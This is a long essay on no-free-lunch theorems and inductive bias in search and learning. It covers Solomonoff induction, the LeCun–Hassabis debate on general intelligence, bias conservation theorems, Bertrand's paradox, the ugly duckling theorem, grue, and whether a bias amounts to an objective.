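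A uniform average over all data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over incompressible data. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem for this case, showing that if the labels are random and the data set is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

They then show that real labels are different. A trained network that gives high probability to the correct labels can be used to compress them, since recording where the network was wrong takes only a few bits. They compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of standard image collections, to well below the size of a plain list. For the images, they also counted the bits needed to store the network and its code.

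Their other experiments suggest that neural networks have a matching preference for simplicity. In one, they took tables from fields such as click prediction and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Such networks are built for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, but the tables have no spatial arrangement. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

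In another experiment they gave GPT-3, a language model, number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. The researchers also generated 100,000 sequences from untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These were simpler on average than sequences of coin flips. At least some of the bias therefore comes from the architecture and the way the weights are initialised.

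Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. Wolpert had replied to an earlier argument of this kind in 2020. He wrote that work based on algorithmic information theory assumes a distribution that favours short programs and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorem.

McDermott's traps are a further difficulty, because describing a trap takes only one more instruction than describing the original function, to exchange two scores. He cites the "almost no free lunch" theorem, which states that for every function on which a search beats random search, there is another of similar complexity on which random search wins. Simplicity in the world is therefore not enough to determine which algorithm to use. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence for a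 more specific claim, that neural networks and real data tend to be simple in compatible ways. That evidence comes from data sets that people chose to collect and label, and it shows a good match between a bias and a set of problems rather than learning without a bias.

### Learning a bias from experience

Perhaps a search could begin without a bias and acquire a suitable one. Agents that rewrite their own code appear to do this. They try changes to their own methods and keep those that help, so they might be expected to adapt to whatever problems they meet.

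Cross-validation is a simple version of the same idea. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even someone who uses 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models can be more than 99% sure that the error on fresh data will be within 3.4 percentage points of the held-out error. Cross-validation therefore seems to choose a bias automatically, with no assumptions about the problem.

Wolpert objects that such guarantees treat the true function as fixed and average over the data sets a researcher might have drawn, while a real researcher has one data set and does not know the function. He also objects that many of them count errors over all cases, including those already seen. To turn these guarantees into statements about unseen cases, given the data in hand, the researcher has to assume something about which functions are likely. The calculation by Goldblum and colleagues is also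 limited because it guarantees only that the two errors will be close together, and both could be high.

His example of anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that does worst on held-out data, is meant to expose the missing assumption. Two scientists might have the same two methods, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. The held-out data are 1, 1 and 0. The first scientist uses cross-validation and predicts 1 from then on. The second uses anti-cross-validation and predicts 0. Half of the possible continuations of the sequence have a 1 next and half have a 0, so neither scientist has an advantage.

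The same holds for longer lists of methods. Once the list is fixed, each scientist's entire procedure turns data into predictions, so it is a learning algorithm and the theorem covers it. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct functions on which anti-cross-validation wins. He and Macready constructed cases in which one algorithm beats another by a margin that the loser never matches on any function, and he speculates that wins of this kind might eventually justify cross-validation.

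He applies the argument to track records as well. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that their fortunes will reverse. The second observer does better in as many possible universes as the first does, even if Jones has been searching at random all along.

A self-rewriting agent is in the same position as the two scientists. However often it changes its code, its first version and the fixed procedure that runs it determine what the agent does after any history of results. The agent and that procedure together form a single search algorithm, so the theorem applies to it.

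Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, work through the problem with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and exactly one in 19 of them gives each possible answer. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But consider

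f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the result is the remainder after division by 19. This function also fits all three observations, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, and it gives f(0) = 9.

Learning theorists recommend choosing a function from a small class, since a large class will contain something that fits the data by luck. The function f(x) = x belongs to the class of straight lines, and its rival belongs to the class of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 361 members here, so size gives no reason to prefer either. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they designed the second class to suit the data, but they ask what makes it look tailored and the straight lines look natural, if not a preference the reader already has. Choosing a small class in advance protects against overfitting, but it doesn't ensure that the class contains anything close to the true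 function.

Past problems alone give a learner no reason to expect that the next one will be f(x) = x, even if the last hundred all were. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this in a corollary that they call meta-no-free-lunch. If every possible function has a serial number, the sequence of problems is itself a function from positions in the sequence to serial numbers. A learner who has solved a hundred problems knows a hundred values of this larger function. By the same count as before, every serial number comes next in an equal share of the possible continuations.

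A toy model of evolution illustrates the point. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from its genes. Each day has one number, and a creature survives if it returns that number unchanged. After three days, with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has returned all three correctly. If the population began as a uniform sample of all possible functions, only one survivor in 19 will get through a fourth day with a new number, the same rate as random guessing.

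A small departure from uniformity greatly changes the outcome. Suppose that 1% of the original creatures compute f(x) = x and the other 99% are random. Only about one random creature in 6,859 survives the first three days, so the creatures that compute f(x) = x make up nearly 99% of the survivors. Nearly 99% of the remaining population then survives the fourth day. Selection has amplified a slight initial bias into an overwhelming one, which it could not do in the uniform population because there was no initial bias to amplify.

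### Preferring what is within reach

Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that the initial bias can be avoided. They look for one that is worth having, and start from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It consults every possible program, and a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. The probability it assigns to a sequence x is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

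where νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i assigns to the sequence and wᵢ is the weight of that program.

No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every program i. If we measure a predictor's loss as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, Solomonoff induction loses at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits more than program i. For a program of weight 2⁻²⁰, the difference is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. A predictor that gives each binary digit a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per digit, so 20 bits hardly matter over a million digits.

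However, the weights depend on the programming language, and a programmer can make any function short by choosing a language that has a brief name for it. Any preference can therefore be presented as a preference for simplicity, so Ebtekar and colleagues drop the idea of absolute simplicity. They favour programs that are easy to reach from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, which is not possible for next year's sports results.

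This also explains the preference for f(x) = x. A learner can easily settle on it after the first observation, f(4) = 4, but nobody could have picked out the rival then, because its formula contains the numbers 8 and 11.

To state their guarantee, Ebtekar and colleagues write q for the background information and M for the version of Solomonoff induction that can consult q. For any rival predictor with code p, and any data x,

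loss of M on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x, given q) + c

I is the number of bits of information about x that the rival's code supplies beyond what q supplies, and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer. So a rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. There is also a proof that no short program can create such information, even with the help of random numbers.

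The guarantee holds for all data, so it requires no assumption about which data are likely. This makes it a better answer to Wolpert than an appeal to the simplicity of past data sets, which assumes that future data will resemble them. But the guarantee covers only how well M predicts relative to rivals that could be written from the same vantage point, so M may predict badly if all of them do about as badly.

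No computer can run M either, because calculating its predictions would require solving the halting problem, that is, determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A computable substitute lacks M's guarantee. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts, and a second predictor, about equally fast, that predicts this sequence correctly and so can outperform the first by an unlimited margin.

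Ebtekar and colleagues treat M as an ideal that large neural networks may roughly approximate, but they call the evidence preliminary. Some of it comes from networks trained only on the output of random programs. They argue that training data alone cannot explain these networks' success, because no finite set of examples determines the right answer for new inputs. They want researchers to find out how much of that success comes from a bias the networks had before training.

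Several philosophers, including Tom Sterkenburg, dispute that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard. Ebtekar and colleagues cite him when they ask what Goldblum and colleagues measure low complexity relative to, and why. Complexity can be measured relative to the vantage point, but the choice of vantage point is harder to justify, because the contents of q are simply given. Two learners with different background information will make different predictions, each with a guarantee relative to its own q, and the theorem does not determine which has the better starting point. A self-rewriting agent that can download software and pretrained models can reach some changes to itself much more easily than others, and much of that bias comes from the people who wrote the software.

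### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025 the no-free-lunch theorem came up in a public argument between two prominent people in AI, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves but are specialised, and that computers easily beat them at chess because human memory cannot hold a large tree of moves.

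Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers that can run any program. He acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but was more impressed that they had invented it.

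LeCun returned to the subject in February 2026 as a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They reject definitions of AI that require competence at everything computable, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. They instead propose the goal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

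The theorem shows that no system does better than chance on average over all possible problems, and neither side disputes this. It offers little support for Hassabis's argument from Turing machines, because being able to represent every function is different from being able to predict one. In the example with 19 numbers, a blank table with 19 rows can store any of the functions, but after 18 observations it still contains no prediction for the last row. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, even histograms can approximate arbitrary functions, so this ability can't explain why neural networks generalise well.

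Goldfeder and colleagues also draw more from the theorem than it contains. They restate it as the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That may be a good argument, but it is separate from the theorem, which does not involve energy or computing time. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. The theorem has no bearing on this, because one AI's success at both tasks could be offset by failure on shuffled problems that nobody needs to solve.

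Whether one system should handle different tasks depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures with purpose-built architecture and training, and research showing that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each. They accept that such training can help when the tasks share structure. Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that a single family of networks, transformers, has taken over work in language, vision and tabular data that used to require separate methods. They also combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty that favoured the small one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets, although each network alone had done well on only one kind.

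The proposed replacement for general intelligence is very broad, since it includes every task that people can do. Such a system would cover nearly all the tasks that people care about, but it would be as narrow as any other when measured against all possible functions. LeCun could therefore call it specialised and Hassabis could call it general without disagreeing about how it would perform on any particular task. It would still have a bias, because it would learn quickly only where its built-in preferences matched the problem.

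## Can a search be free of bias?

LeCun and Hassabis accept that any real learner is specialised to some extent. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias cannot generalise. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

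In the oatmeal example, a learner that had tasted six of the eight kinds of bowl was left with four possible labellings of the other two. A learner with no bias has no reason to rule out any of the four, so it can repeat the labels of the six kinds it has tasted but can't predict the other two. Suppose all the hot bowls so far were tasty and all the cold ones were not. A learner that prefers rules with a single feature could settle on "hot is tasty, cold is not" and so predict both remaining kinds.

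This argument concerns one learner with one set of examples, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems average over possible problems. Adding more examples doesn't help until the learner has seen every kind. The learner could guess by tossing a coin, but it would do no better than chance.

Even the learner with no bias relied on somebody's choice to describe the bowls by temperature, brightness and smell. Two bowls that match on all three count as the same case, even if one contains sugar and the other salt. Mitchell's argument starts with the list of cases already chosen, and so do the theorems that extend it to search.

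### The theorems on bias

Montañez and colleagues treat learning as a search through possible rules, so they can restate Mitchell's point for every kind of search. As before, the bias towards a target is the chance that an average pick hits it, minus the chance that a uniformly random pick does.

A search might pick one of ten candidates half the time and divide its other picks equally among the remaining nine. Uniform sampling would pick each candidate 10% of the time, so the bias towards the favoured candidate is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Each of the others has a probability of about 0.056 and a bias of about −0.044. Those nine biases add up to −0.4, which cancels the bias towards the favoured candidate.

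The conservation theorem generalises this sum. For any algorithm, any source of information and any target size k, the biases towards all targets of that size add up to zero. The ten candidates form 45 pairs, and uniform sampling hits any given pair 20% of the time. The bias is about +0.356 for each of the nine pairs that include the favourite and about −0.089 for each of the other 36. The first group sums to +3.2 and the second to −3.2, so the total is zero.

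The theorem holds because every candidate belongs to the same number of targets of size k. Adding up a search's chances of success over all those targets therefore counts each candidate's probability that many times. The probabilities sum to one, so the total is the same for every search, including uniform sampling, and the difference between any search's total and that of uniform sampling is zero.

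The futility theorem states that a search with zero bias towards a target hits it, on an average pick, exactly as often as uniform sampling. This is true by definition, because the bias is the difference between those two rates. The published proof ends by expressing the success rate as the bias plus the uniform rate and then setting the bias to zero.

A further theorem limits how many targets one algorithm can strongly favour. Let p be the share of the search space that a target occupies, and let b be a chosen level of bias. Then

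share of targets with bias of at least b ≤ p / (p + b)

With ten candidates, targets of one candidate each and b = 0.4, the limit is 0.1/0.5, or two targets in ten, because a bias of +0.4 requires a probability of 0.5 and only two candidates can each have that much. With 1,000 candidates and a required bias of +0.1, a search can favour at most nine of them.

The limit is much looser for weak biases. A search over ten candidates that never picks the tenth, and picks the others equally often, has a bias of about +0.011 towards nine of the ten targets. Montañez and colleagues write in their abstract that no algorithm can be favourably biased towards many distinct targets at once, which is true only of large biases. A search can slightly favour most of the space, and one can measure how much of the space it favours.

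These results are less surprising than their names suggest. The framework reduces each search to the average probability of picking each candidate, and everything above follows from these probabilities being non-negative and summing to one. This makes the theorems very secure, and they hold equally for a loaded die. McDermott objected to the 1997 theorem on the grounds that real sets of problems are not closed under permutation. Montañez and colleagues correctly reply that their results don't need that condition, since probabilities sum to one whatever the problems are.

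But a version of his complaint still applies. The conservation theorem is about the sum of biases over all targets of a given size, and with 1,000 candidates there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible targets of size ten. Nearly all of them are arbitrary collections that nobody would look for. A search could therefore be biased towards every target people care about, with all of the compensating negative bias falling on the rest.

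### Where the information comes from

The bias in these theorems is an average over the information that a search might receive, so the same algorithm can have different biases in different settings. Suppose a prize is in one of ten boxes, and a searcher gets a note that names a box and always opens that box. If the notes name all ten boxes equally often, wherever the prize is, the searcher opens each box 10% of the time and has no bias towards any of them. If the note is always right, the same searcher has a bias of +0.9 towards the box with the prize.

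A second searcher always opens the box after the one named on the note. This searcher also has zero bias towards every box when the notes are uninformative, but never finds the prize when they are accurate, which gives a bias of −0.1. The two searchers' bias values therefore differ only when the notes carry information.

In the published version of the paper, Montañez and colleagues write that they use "bias" both for the measured deviation from uniform sampling and for the underlying predisposition that causes it. The searchers with uninformative notes have a predisposition but show no deviation. So a search with zero measured bias may still have built-in preferences, although non-zero measured bias does show that something in the algorithm or its information departs from uniformity.

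In one of the paper's examples, a learner chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label some data, of which 2¹⁰ are good enough. If the learner has no bias towards the good labellings, the chance of drawing a data set on which it succeeds with at least half its picks is at most 2⁻⁸⁹. This bound does not apply to ordinary machine learning, where the training labels come from the rule that the learner is trying to find. Like the accurate note, these labels give a learner that fits them a large positive bias towards the target. Montañez and colleagues say that all successful machine learning depends on a positive relation between targets and information.

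A theorem in the same paper also limits how often a different source of information can repair a search. Suppose the target is 1% of the space, and the search has no bias towards it when all the available information resources are equally likely. Then at most 2% of the possible ways to weight those resources would give the search a bias of +0.5 or more. This share is measured by volume, which treats every weighting as equally plausible. The theorem therefore shows that someone choosing at random is unlikely to find a good source. Engineers don't choose their data at random, and the theorem leaves open how hard it is for an informed person to find one.

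### A search without bias

Uniform sampling has no bias towards any target, whatever its size. So the claim that no search can be free of bias, taken literally, is false under the most careful definition available. Uniform sampling can be written in one line of code, but it does no better than chance.

Uniform random sampling isn't the only search with zero bias. Another search could arrange ten candidates in a ring, pick one at random and then pick its clockwise neighbour. Each candidate is equally likely to come up on each pick, so this search also has zero bias towards every target. If the target consists of two candidates on opposite sides of the ring, the search finds at least one of them 40% of the time, compared with about 37.8% for two different candidates drawn at random. If the target is two neighbours, the ring search succeeds only 30% of the time.

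So a search with no measured bias can beat uniform sampling, although the paper concludes that "unbiased algorithms are useless". The futility theorem is correct about the average pick, but it does not cover the chance of at least one success in a run, which depends on how the picks relate to each other. The ring search wastes fewer picks when the target is spread out, but its success rate averaged over all 45 pairs is again 37.8%, as the 1997 theorem requires.

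Montañez and colleagues had good reason to measure success per pick, since searches differ in how many picks they make. But the choice affects which searches count as unbiased. If we treat each complete run as a single outcome, the ring search is heavily biased, because it can produce only ten of the 45 possible pairs.

The list of candidates matters in the same way. Suppose the ten candidates in the earlier example, where the search picks its favourite half the time, are behaviours of a robot whose controller can be any of 18 programs. Nine programs produce the favourite behaviour, and the other nine each produce a different one of the remaining behaviours. Drawing uniformly from the programs gives the favourite a probability of 9/18 and each of the others 1/18. This is the same search as before, and its bias is +0.4 when measured over behaviours but zero when measured over programs.

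Any search whose probabilities are fractions is equivalent to drawing uniformly at random from a list that repeats each outcome in proportion to its probability. Whether a search counts as biased therefore depends on which list it is compared with.

### Uniform over what?

In *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel traces the idea behind uniform sampling to Bernoulli and quotes the version that John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference: if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, they are equally probable relative to that knowledge. The principle works well for dice, where everyone agrees that the alternatives are the six faces.

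For many search spaces people would not agree so easily. There are eight strings of three binary digits. Sorted by how many 1s they contain, they fall into groups of unequal size:

| Number of 1s | Strings | Chance if all strings are equally likely | Chance if all counts are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
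| 3 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

No procedure for sampling three-bit strings can be uniform over both the strings and the number of 1s they contain. If every string is equally likely, getting exactly one 1 is three times as likely as getting none. If every number of 1s is equally likely, and the string is then chosen uniformly from those with that number, 000 is three times as likely as 001.

The unevenness grows with string length. With 100 digits, about 96% of all strings contain between 40 and 60 1s, so a uniform sampler of strings would rarely produce one outside that range. If the strings were robot controllers and the count of 1s were the behaviour of interest, an observer might reasonably say the sampler was stuck in that range.

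Programs raise a further problem, since there is no longest program. Shackel notes that one cannot assign equal probabilities to the members of a countably infinite set, meaning one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Probabilities must add up to 1, but these would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were any larger. The set of all possible program texts is countably infinite, so it cannot be sampled uniformly. An engineer can impose a maximum length, but just over half of all binary strings up to a given length have exactly that length. A uniform sampler would therefore mostly produce programs near the limit, and changing the limit would change what it tends to produce.

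When the possibilities form a continuum, the trouble is harder to see. In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem about a chord drawn at random in a circle. (A chord is a straight line that joins two points on the circle.) He asked for the probability that it is shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the same circle. Later writers usually ask for the probability that it is longer, and his three ways of choosing the chord then give three answers:

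- Choose one end of the chord, then choose its direction at random. A third of the directions give a long chord, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, anywhere from zero to the full radius. The chord is long if the distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the disc. The chord is long if the midpoint falls within a smaller disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

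Each method applies the principle of indifference, and each treats a different quantity as evenly spread. Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed.

Shackel explains why the chords themselves do not determine the answer. Spreading probability evenly over a continuum requires a measure, a rule that determines how large each part is. For numbers between 2 and 4 the usual measure is length, so intervals of equal length get equal probability. Chords have no measure of their own, so people borrow one by matching each chord to a number or a point, such as its distance from the centre or its midpoint. There are infinitely many ways to make the match, and Shackel thinks it likely that every probability between 0 and 1 would result from some choice of measure.

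A finite search space has the same problem. Its candidates can be counted, but somebody must first decide what to count as one candidate, as the eight strings and the 18 programs show.

### Why novelty needs a choice of differences

Novelty search compares candidates with each other rather than with a reference distribution, so it needs to know only how different two behaviours are. The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969, implies that this difference also depends on a prior choice.

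Three objects, A, B and C, can be divided into those that have a property and those that don't in eight ways, including the cases where all or none of them have it. If each division counts as a property, there are eight possible properties. The table shows all eight for each pair of objects.

| True of | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both lack it | both lack it | both lack it |
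| A only | differ | differ | both lack it |
| B only | differ | both lack it | differ |
| C only | both lack it | differ | differ |
| A and B | both have it | differ | differ |
| A and C | differ | both have it | differ |
| B and C | differ | differ | both have it |
| all three | both have it | both have it | both have it |

In every column, the two objects share two properties, both lack two others and differ on the remaining four. If A and B are ducklings and C is a cygnet, the two ducklings are no more alike than either is like the cygnet.

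For a larger number of objects, n, a property shared by two given objects must include both of them and can include or exclude each of the other n − 2. There are therefore 2ⁿ⁻² shared properties, whichever two objects are chosen. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman making this count in 1972, and draws the absurd consequence that a raven is as similar to a writing desk as it is to a magpie.

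Novelty search can reward "different" behaviour only after a person or a trained model has determined which differences count and how much. The behaviour descriptor specifies these differences. Suppose two robots stop a metre apart near the start of a maze and a third stops in a far corridor. Measured by final position, the third is the novel one. But if all possible properties counted equally, any two of the robots would differ on exactly half of them. Every behaviour that was not an exact repeat would then get the same sparseness score, so selection would have no basis for choosing among them and the search would drift at random.

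Blumson examines several proposals for avoiding the choice by denying that some of the eight properties are real, and the table shows how two of them fail. The first admits only properties that something actually has. This removes the top row, but each pair still has two properties in common and differs on four. The second admits only the most specific properties, each of which belongs to one object here. Then no pair has anything in common, and all pairs are again equally alike. Blumson also shows that the philosopher David Armstrong's theory, which accepts some combined properties and rejects others, implies that each thing has only one property, so any two different things have nothing in common.

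Blumson's own solution keeps all the properties but gives them different weights. The similarity of two objects is then the total weight of the properties they share, divided by the total weight of the properties that at least one of them has. With equal weights, every pair in the table scores 1/3. If the property "A and B" has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the two ducklings, A and B, score 11/15, while A and the cygnet, C, score only 2/15.

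Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman thought they reflect what matters to people, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson finds that we can't calculate the weights of other properties by simply adding the weights of a few basic ones. Suppose red and yellow have equal weight, and so do orange and purple. By addition, "red or orange" would have the same weight as "yellow or purple", although red things look like orange things and yellow things don't look like purple ones. He replaces the equation with an inequality, which allows the right weights but doesn't determine them, so the knowledge that red is close to orange still has to come from somewhere else.

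### Green, grue and the choice of language

Goodman is better known for a puzzle about prediction. Every emerald observed so far has been green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", for things that are either observed and green or unobserved and blue. Every observed emerald has therefore also been grue. The puzzle is why we conclude that all emeralds are green rather than that all are grue, which would make the unobserved ones blue.

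"Grue" seems more artificial than "green" because we have to mention observation to define it in our vocabulary. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which means blue and observed, or green and unobserved, "green" would seem artificial, because it would have to be defined as grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem about how conclusions depend on language.

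Novelty search can use a grue-like descriptor. Say a robot is a "norther" if it stops in the north half of the maze during the first 100 generations, or in the south half after that. If every robot in the first 100 generations was a norther, then a robot that stops in the north half in generation 101 is the first one that isn't, so it counts as new. A robot that stops in the south half is another norther, so it counts as more of the same, even though no robot has stopped there before. No experimenter would use this descriptor, but nothing in the algorithm rules it out.

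*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular reply to the grue paradox. If nobody had observed a particular green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Pennock (1998), in *Evidential Relevance and the Grue Paradox*, agrees that if support is just a count of instances, observed emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. He argues that a causal account of evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses, but allows that the puzzle may remain unsolved as a version of the general problem of induction. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, concludes instead that we should stop explaining similarity by shared properties.

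The first two replies depend on knowledge of how the world works, for example that looking at an emerald doesn't change its colour. The same kind of knowledge rules out "norther", because a maze doesn't turn upside down after 100 generations. This is a good reason to prefer one descriptor to another, so critics of novelty search should not infer from the ugly duckling theorem that all descriptors are equally arbitrary. But the reason comes from experience with mazes, so a search that relies on it still has a bias, though a well-chosen one.

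### Can symmetry pick the right measure?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the best-known argument that the principle of indifference can give a single answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) blames Bertrand's paradox on applying the principle to events, for example by treating equal distances or equal areas as equally likely. He applies it to problems instead, so that two people whose problems are the same in every respect they know about should assign the same probabilities.

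Bertrand's question does not mention which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies. If it has a definite answer, Jaynes reasons, that answer can't depend on any of these. He then works out what each requirement implies for the position of the chord's midpoint. Since the direction doesn't matter, the probability can depend only on the midpoint's distance from the centre. Since the size doesn't matter, the chance that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre of a circle of radius R must have the form

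(r/R)^q

for some positive number q. A chord is long when r is less than R/2, so the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. The method based on random directions, which gave 1/3, doesn't have this form for all r and drops out. The other two survive, with q = 1 giving 1/2 and q = 2 giving 1/4.

Only one of them meets the last requirement. Jaynes imagines tossing long straws onto a floor with two overlapping circles of the same size. A straw that crosses both makes a chord in each, and the probabilities have to agree. They agree only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

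He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested this by standing and tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor until 128 had crossed it. The chord lengths closely matched the prediction. His explanation is that any other distribution would give different results for circles in slightly different places, and someone who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to produce that difference. He made the same point about cards. All hands are equally probable to someone who doesn't know the deck's original order, and anyone whose deals depart from those probabilities is controlling the shuffle. Maxwell's successful predictions about gases in the nineteenth century also began from a judgement about which cases were equally possible.

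*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that Jaynes's three symmetries don't determine a single distribution even for chords. Drory keeps the symmetries and changes only how someone selects the chord. Jaynes's result for straws is therefore weak evidence that searches have one natural distribution from which to measure bias.

In one version, the experimenter throws darts at the circle and turns a straw around each dart that lands inside until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle is then moved slightly, the dart stays where it is but becomes the midpoint of a different chord, whereas a thrown straw stayed on the same line and the midpoint changed. For the circle's position not to matter here, darts must be equally likely to land in any two regions of equal area, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

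In another version, the experimenter stands at the centre, spins a needle, walks in the direction it points until reaching the circle, and spins again to get the direction of the chord. Both results are angles, so the size of the circle doesn't matter. Its position doesn't matter either, because the experimenter must know where the centre is before starting. The procedure still doesn't specify which way the experimenter faces at each spin. Treating all facing directions alike makes all angles equally likely, which gives an answer of 1/3. Drory also reports an experiment with falling sticks that supports 1/3, so Jaynes's straws are not the only physical test.

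Drory thinks Jaynes's analysis described tossing straws from the beginning, so the tosses did not confirm an abstract analysis of random chords. Shackel also thinks Jaynes replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one. Jaynes admitted that he could not apply his method clearly to some problems. One is to find the probability that a mixture of wine and water is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is evenly spread, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries.

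For strings of three binary digits, the method's result depends on which changes leave the problem the same. Suppose the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary at each position, so that swapping them at any single position changes nothing. Such swaps can turn any string into any other, so each of the eight must have probability 1/8. Suppose instead that the problem stays the same only if we reorder the positions or swap the labels everywhere at once. Then 000 and 111 must be equally likely, and the other six strings must be equally likely to one another, but the two groups can divide the probability in any proportion. Uniform sampling of strings and uniform sampling of counts both meet this condition.

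Symmetry can fix a reference distribution once somebody has stated which changes make no difference, and a physical process sometimes settles that. If a factory produces robots with random faults, the distribution of faults that actually occurs is a sensible baseline for a search through them. No similar process provides a baseline for code that an agent writes for itself. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but whether two programs that behave alike should count once or twice depends on what the person measuring the bias wants to know.

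## Is a bias the same as an objective?

The theorems on bias never mention objectives, so the hidden-objective critique needs a further step to get from one to the other. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Every search that does better than chance is biased.
2. A bias towards some outcomes is an objective.
3. Therefore every search that does better than chance has an objective.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about chance is safe as long as we count successes per pick, because a search with no bias towards a target then hits it exactly as often as uniform sampling does. The claim that a bias is an objective is harder to assess, because people use the word "objective" for at least five things:

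- an uneven spread of outcomes, compared with some reference distribution
- a selection rule, meaning that part of the procedure keeps some candidates and drops others
- a score that the procedure acts to raise or lower
- a fixed end state, meaning a candidate or set of candidates that the search is heading for
- a goal that a person intends or that the system itself represents, for example as a stored description of the place to reach

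If "objective" means only an uneven spread of outcomes, a bias is an objective by definition, and the conclusion just restates the first premise. The argument is informative only if the word has one of its other four meanings: a selection rule, a score, an end state or a goal. Someone then has to show that a bias always comes with one of these.

### Biases without objectives

A die with a hidden weight might come up six half the time, a bias towards six of 1/2 − 1/6, or about +0.33. Nothing in the die compares the faces or keeps a record of earlier throws, so the chance of a six is still a half after a long run without one. If someone loaded the die to cheat, the goal is the cheat's. An air bubble left by accident during manufacture could produce the same odds.

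Some searches resemble the die, though a critic could object that a die doesn't look for anything. In the earlier example with three candidates whose scores never fall from left to right, a search that tries the right-hand candidate and then the middle one finds a 1 on three of the four possible functions. Drawing two different candidates at random finds a 1 only two-thirds of the time, averaged over the same four functions. The fixed order does better than random drawing even though it ignores every score. An engineer might have chosen that order for a good reason, but it would work equally well if they had chosen it by tossing a coin.

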